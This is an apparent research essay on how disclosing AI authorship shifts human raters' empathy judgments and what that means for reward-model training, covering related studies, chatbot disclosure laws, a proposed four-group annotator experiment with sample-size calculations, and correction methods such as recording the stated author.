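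In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026), 261 people in Japan read texts written entirely by AI and rated the supposed human author. The researchers then told each reader that AI had written or edited some percentage of the text, from 0 to 100, and asked for the ratings again. The higher the stated percentage, the less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable the author seemed. Perceived caring fell most for personal messages, such as a letter to a friend in hospital.

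Readers who reported knowing more about AI reacted less strongly to increases in the AI's share. For perceived caring, only skill at recognising and resisting AI's influence on one's own decisions predicted a weaker reaction. If the researchers standardised their measures, as the pattern of results suggests, readers one standard deviation above average on this skill reacted about a sixth less strongly to the same increase.

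These readers were judging a person who had used AI, not an AI speaking for itself. Someone who has a chatbot write to a sick friend can seem lazy or insincere, a complaint no one would make about the chatbot. Knowing more about AI might make readers more forgiving of the person without making them like sympathy from a chatbot.

Other evidence also points to a small effect. In an experiment on personal messages described by the University of Michigan, people who used AI at least every other day penalised disclosed AI use only slightly less than others did. In the study by Jain and colleagues, people who trusted robots more rated ChatGPT's advice somewhat more practical (r = 0.25), but not significantly more authentic. Li and colleagues found that familiarity with ChatGPT made a clearer difference to ratings of essays and stories.

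Familiarity may also help raters notice stock phrases and identify AI text, as the skilled raters of therapy transcripts did. An experienced rater could then mind AI authorship less but suspect it more often, and it is unclear which change would affect ratings more.

Some raters may have a reason to dislike AI. Therapists who rate an AI therapist are judging a possible competitor, and Dolan notes that the psychology students may have had biases that the general public does not share. Preference raters are in a similar position, since AI judges already do part of their work. Research on art gives some support to the idea that a sense of threat affects ratings. *Defending humankind* (Millet et al., 2023) found that an AI label lowered opinions of an artwork more among people who believed that creativity is uniquely human. People who believe the same about empathy might react the same way to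 a chatbot's condolences.

When one reply is human and the other is from AI, a rater who feels threatened by AI could favour the human one. If AI wrote both, resentment of AI in general would count equally against each. But the rater might resent the better reply more, because it comes closer to replacing a person, and so prefer the worse one. None of these studies measured how threatened raters felt, and paid raters also have a reason to like AI, since its development provides their income.

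### Where the comparison with consumers holds

| How paid raters differ from consumers | Likely influence on the author-label effect | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|
| They usually compare two AI replies | A general penalty cancels out | Fails for these pairs |
| They judge support meant for someone else | Weaker, but still enough to change choices | Holds in part: naming the authors moved 11 to 12% of choices for Ovsyannikova and colleagues |
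| Some have clinical training | Unclear, and it may help them recognise AI | Seems to hold, but no study gave clinicians and the public the same texts and author labels |
| They follow written rules about claimed feelings | An official penalty can replace a private one and be much larger | Fails, since consumers follow no such rules |
| They receive fixed pay | Little or no change | Holds |
| They earn more for matching set answers | Depends on the beliefs of whoever set the answers | Untested for empathy |
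| They earn more for agreeing with each other | Can strengthen a shared penalty | Untested for empathy |
| They know AI writing well | Slightly weaker, though they may suspect AI more often | Holds in part: Nakano and colleagues found a milder reaction among readers who knew more about AI |
| Some may feel threatened by AI | Stronger in mixed pairs | Untested in paid raters |

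## Should raters be told who wrote the text, and how can the effect be measured and corrected?

Chatbot developers should usually tell raters that an AI wrote both replies, because users will know it too. Blind ratings are better when the developer wants to judge the words alone. Neither kind of rating measures whether a reply helps someone in the long run, so developers have to follow users over time to find out.

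### Blind ratings and the quality of the words

Reward models usually score only the text, so it seems reasonable to have raters judge only the text, without being told who wrote it. Attitudes to AI also change. Zehnle and colleagues found that consumers' average penalty for AI shrank after 2019. A reward model trained on ratings from people who were told the author might preserve a prejudice that users have since dropped.

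People also send some of what a chatbot writes under their own names. Someone who asks ChatGPT to draft a condolence letter may want to include "My heart broke when I heard", which may be true of them. A reward model that had learned to penalise the sentence would make the letter worse.

However, people who confide in a chatbot know they are talking to one, so a blind rater's reaction may be a poor guide to theirs. A blind rater who imagines that a kind stranger wrote the text may reward a claim of shared grief that a user would find hollow. The condolence letter is a better argument for telling raters more, because raters who know that a person will sign it can judge it as a letter from that person.

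### Informed ratings and how users will react

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an AI's known limitations before they state their preferences, and showing them its current behaviour as training goes on. Their theory concerns an AI's abilities, so it doesn't directly cover authorship, since a chatbot can write "I feel your pain" as easily as a person can. But their reasoning plausibly extends to authorship, because preference labels predict users' reactions better when raters know what users know.

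They also distinguish calibration, which corrects raters' beliefs by showing them a representative sample of an AI's behaviour, from manipulation, which steers their choices by hiding its failures. When raters compare replies for empathy, the instructions can say that an AI wrote both, which is a plain fact, but should leave out "The author has no feelings", a contested claim that would push raters towards one of the replies.

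The law increasingly requires chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Chatbots in the European Union have had to do so since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The duty does not apply where this is obvious from the context, as the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains.

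By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Washington's law goes furthest, because it will require providers to stop chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

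These duties protect users and don't settle what a company should tell a rater who reads saved replies, but they make it safer to assume that users know they are talking to an AI. However, some states require a notice only at the start of a conversation, and people forget, as many participants did in the first experiment by Festor and colleagues. A rater who sees "AI" above every reply may react more strongly than a user who saw one notice an hour ago.

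Raters may also react less strongly than users, as third parties seemed to in the rating experiments. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences, so ratings from people told who wrote the text only approximate what users will feel.

If users like every AI reply slightly less, changing the wording won't fix that, so a model can learn only from the part of the author-label effect that depends on what the reply says. This is a good reason to tell raters comparing two replies that an AI wrote both. A general dislike of AI then cancels out, while a dislike of AI claiming to have feelings still affects their choices.

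### Choosing an author and choosing a reply

People also decide whether to ask a chatbot for support at all, a choice that Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht studied in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In the first three studies, participants imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked from two decks of cards, marked "HUMAN" and "AI", and read a reply that really came from that source. They picked the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time. In the fourth study, participants described their own experiences and chose a human to respond 58% of the time.

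The participants nevertheless rated the AI's replies as more empathic. On a 7-point scale, the AI's lead was 0.83 in the second study, where undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies. The lead was only 0.18 in the third study, where the human replies were picked for their quality or written by trained crisis responders. In the fourth study, it was 0.26. Participants rated only replies from the source they had chosen, so some of the lead may come from people choosing the AI when they expected it to help.

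The participants chose an author before reading the reply, so their choices don't show that informed people prefer human empathy or that a reward model should learn this preference. A preference label compares two texts that the rater has read, and a person typing to a chatbot has already chosen the AI.

In the first and fourth studies, about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time, and people like them are probably more common among chatbot users than in the general public. A developer who wants to predict users' reactions should therefore recruit raters who already turn to chatbots for support.

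### The user's later welfare

Someone can like a reply without benefiting from it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which AI companions temporarily relieved loneliness because people felt heard. In another study, texting an AI companion daily reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned person, though the people in the human group had first met face to face. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that heavy, emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and worsen loneliness.

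A reply such as "I'm always here for you" could win both blind and informed comparisons and still encourage that dependence. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers adjusted an AI to seek or avoid a relationship with its users. The relationship-seeking version raised people's intentions to seek AI companionship by 5.83 percentage points. A rater comparing two replies cannot see later effects like this one, although a stronger intention is not itself a harm.

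Later welfare is hard to train on because it takes weeks to measure and depends on much besides one reply. A company would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in loneliness between users of two chat models. It could run such a trial to compare two finished models, but not to compare thousands of pairs of replies. Welfare trials can therefore reveal that a reward model has misdirected training, but they can't easily replace preference labels.

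### Whether "I feel your pain" earns a reward

Suppose two replies are identical except that one contains "I feel your pain" and the other "That sounds so painful". Blind raters imagine that a person wrote them, and 55% choose "I feel your pain". A Bradley-Terry model scores that reply 0.20 higher. Now suppose informed raters penalise the claim by 0.31, the same as the hypothetical penalty for "My heart broke". The reply now scores 0.11 lower than the alternative, and 47% choose it.

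Training could turn this small difference into a large one. Suppose a chat model uses "I feel your pain" in half of these replies and the alternative in the other half. In the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, with β set to 5, it would use the phrase 73% of the time after training on the blind labels and 37% after training on the informed ones.

For some users, the law may matter more than raters' preferences. New York's governor signed a law on companion chatbots and children on 28 October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) prohibits outputs suggesting that a chatbot "experiences human emotions". The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers users whose age the operator has not checked. Other clauses restrict flattery and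 unprompted questions about the user's emotions.

"I feel your pain" might break this rule, or a court might treat it as a figure of speech. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that the law leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A company would do better to enforce such a ban with a separate check than through preference labels, because if raters rejected the phrase to protect children in New York, the reward model would score it lower for everyone.

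### An experiment with working annotators

A single experiment could show whether beliefs about authorship change preference labels for empathy and whether the change reaches a reward model. It would use annotators who already label data for a living, at their usual pay. For each pair, they would read a message from someone in distress and choose the more empathic of two replies. Everyone would work from the same set of pairs, but the company would randomly assign annotators to one of four groups:

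| Group | What annotators learn about the authors | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing; a "supporter" answers a "seeker" | Shows what annotators choose when left to guess |
| Both AI | An AI wrote both replies | Matches what chatbot users know |
| Both human | People wrote both replies | Shows, next to the both-AI group, whether the belief counts against some replies more than others |
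| Mixed | A person wrote one and an AI the other, with the author labels swapped for half the annotators | Shows how far author labels shift choices when they differ |

The group told that humans wrote both texts is necessary because annotators who are told nothing may assume that an AI wrote everything. They would then make the same choices as the group told that an AI wrote both texts, even if believing this affected their choices a great deal.

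In the main pairs, both replies would be the same length and give the same advice, but one would claim to share the person's feelings and the other would show an understanding of them. Annotators would also see some pairs in which one reply was clearly better. If annotators who believed an AI wrote both replies chose the better one less often than other annotators, the belief would be making them care less about quality.

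A language model could write all the replies, which would make some of the author labels false. Annotators would have to agree beforehand to receive incomplete information, and the company would tell them the truth afterwards. The guidelines should not include a rule on whether a chatbot may claim feelings. Otherwise the experiment would partly measure how well annotators follow that rule.

After making all their choices, annotators would guess who wrote each reply in a sample. Guessing earlier could influence the choices, as it may have done in *Too Good to Be Real?*.

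Annotators should also explain a few of their choices in writing, as they did in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). The researchers ran those explanations through an AI detector and excluded anyone who had used AI to write them. The same check is useful here because an annotator who asks a chatbot which reply is better is submitting its answer instead of their own judgment.

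#### How many annotators it would take

Suppose the company wants to detect a shift of 5 percentage points in how often annotators choose the reply that claims shared feelings, starting from about 50%. If every choice were independent, each group would need

n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 choices

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. The loneliness trial needed the same number of people because an evenly split choice between two options has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, so a 5-point shift is a tenth of a standard deviation.

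One annotator's choices tend to resemble each other, so the earlier formula for raters' shared errors applies here too. If each annotator makes m choices with a correlation of ρ between them, the company needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many choices. In the four studies by Wenger and colleagues, the corresponding figure for choosing between the decks ranged from 0.01 to 0.15. With 40 choices per annotator, this gives:

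| Correlation between one annotator's choices | Choices per group | Annotators per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,200 | 55 |
| 0.10 | 7,700 | 192 |
| 0.15 | 10,700 | 269 |

One person's choices between replies may be more or less correlated than their choices between decks, so 0.10 is only a planning figure. At that correlation, the four groups would need 768 annotators in total, making about 31,000 choices. Asking each person for more choices would save few people, since even at 100 choices each the company would need 171 annotators per group instead of 192. Testing three comparisons instead of one, with a stricter threshold for each, would require about a third more choices.

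Collecting this many comparisons is ambitious but possible. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* reports 10,920 blind comparisons, about a third as many. Finding enough annotators may be harder, since OpenAI used only about 40 contractors for InstructGPT.

A small team of annotators could instead work under every condition in separate sessions, starting with the blind one. Each annotator's general leanings would then largely cancel out. Roughly 40 people making 40 choices in each session would be enough if they reacted similarly to the author labels. But they might guess the study's purpose after the second session, and the results might not apply to other annotators.

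#### From choices to reward models

Engineers would then train a reward model on each group's choices, starting from the same language model. They would repeat the training several times, because any two reward models differ somewhat by chance. With 7,680 choices per group, four annotators could judge each of 1,920 pairs. That is a small number of pairs for training, but not far below the about 2,800 that Huang and colleagues collected.

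Each reward model would score new pairs of replies that differed only in a claim to share someone's feelings. Suppose annotators in the both-AI group rejected such claims more often than those in the both-human group. If the reward models trained on the two groups' labels also scored the claims differently, then annotators' beliefs about who wrote the replies would have affected the reward models. If the models scored the claims alike, either training would have failed to reproduce the difference between the groups, or there would be too few labels for it to show.

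The experiment should end with people describing their own troubles to a chatbot they know is an AI and choosing between two new replies. The reward model that best predicted their choices would show which instructions to give raters when the aim is to please users. This step would also test whether third-party raters can stand in for the people who need support.

### Correcting the effect

#### Hiding the author

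Blinding is easy, but raters can still guess who wrote the text. Chen (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them made by AI. They judged whether a human had made each picture and were asked to name a favourite. For every picture, people who liked it best were more likely to believe that a human had made it. Among the people most negative about AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, compared with 60% of those most positive. People's attitudes to AI art were related to their choices even without author labels.

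Chen found the same link between liking and perceived human authorship in an earlier poetry experiment with 230 people. As with the guesses that Zhu and colleagues collected, the link doesn't show which judgement came first.

A developer could hide the author better by removing stock phrases and other signs of AI before raters see the replies, but this would also remove part of what raters are supposed to judge. If the conversation is plainly with a chatbot, hiding the author achieves little. In that case, telling raters that both replies come from an AI at least gives them all the same information.

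#### Showing the author after the first choice

Raters could choose between two replies without knowing who wrote them, then learn who did and choose again. The developer would then have both a blind and an informed preference from the same person for the same pair.

Nakano and colleagues did something similar with ratings. Each reader rated four texts and learned the supposed share of AI writing in each before moving on to the next. After the first text, readers knew that the experiment was about AI, so their initial ratings of the other three were not fully blind. Raters should therefore make all their first choices before they see any author labels.

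Asking raters the same question again also suggests to them that they should change their answer. Nakano and colleagues told some readers that AI had written 0% of a text, but some of those readers then praised the author for working without AI, so this was not a neutral comparison. A better control would be to ask some raters to choose again without giving them any new information.

Other raters may keep their first choice to seem consistent. In the beer experiment, people who learned about the vinegar only after tasting hardly changed their preference. Revealing the author after raters have chosen may therefore understate how users react when they know from the start.

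#### Replacing people with model raters

Many model raters also favour text labelled as human-written, so using them does not avoid the problem. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), every AI reviewer gave significantly lower ratings when told the author was an AI. Statements that AI had helped with the writing, code or research made no significant difference.

An engineer can give a model the same pair of replies twice with the author labels swapped, and the second answer will not depend on memory of the first, as it could with a person who remembers the pair. Averaging the two answers removes much of the author-label effect, as long as the human label helps both replies about equally.

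Averaging does not remove a model's preference for a familiar style. It also can't show how users will react, so the developer still has to compare the model's choices with those of people who know they are talking to an AI.

#### Keeping different data apart

If some raters knew who wrote the replies and others did not, a developer can train the reward model on only one group's labels. Otherwise, a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues implies that the model will average over the two groups' judgments.

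Dropping a tenth of the labels widens the margins of error by about 5%, while dropping half widens them by about 41%. Discarding a small batch collected under different instructions is therefore easy to justify, but discarding half the labels makes sense only if the instructions substantially changed raters' choices.

#### Recording what raters knew

The most useful remedy is to store what each rater was told about the authors and give this to the reward model along with the text. The score becomes r(x, y, z), where x is the user's message, y is the reply and z is the stated author. For two replies,

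P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A, z_A) − r(x, B, z_B))

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) uses a similar score to allow for differences between annotators, but its method has to estimate z. Author labels are easier to handle because the company knows what it told its raters.

Most developers would have to start recording the stated author of each reply. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the preference datasets available for analysis typically contain the prompts, replies and choices, often with timestamps and sometimes with rater identities. Adding a field for the stated author would take almost no effort.

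The field helps only if raters are told different things, preferably at random. If everyone who rates grief conversations knows an AI wrote the replies, while nobody who rates cooking advice does, the reward model can't separate the effect of the author label from that of the subject. Randomising the author labels for a small share of the data would help separate them. It would also help show why raters dislike a phrase such as "I'm really sorry to hear that". If they find it stale, it should score lower under every author label, but if they object to hearing it from a machine, it should score lower mainly when they think an AI wrote it.

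When engineers use the reward model to train a chatbot, they can set z to match the situation. "My heart broke" might score poorly in a reply to the person who found the glasses, where the author is an AI, but well in a condolence letter that a user will sign, where the author is a person.
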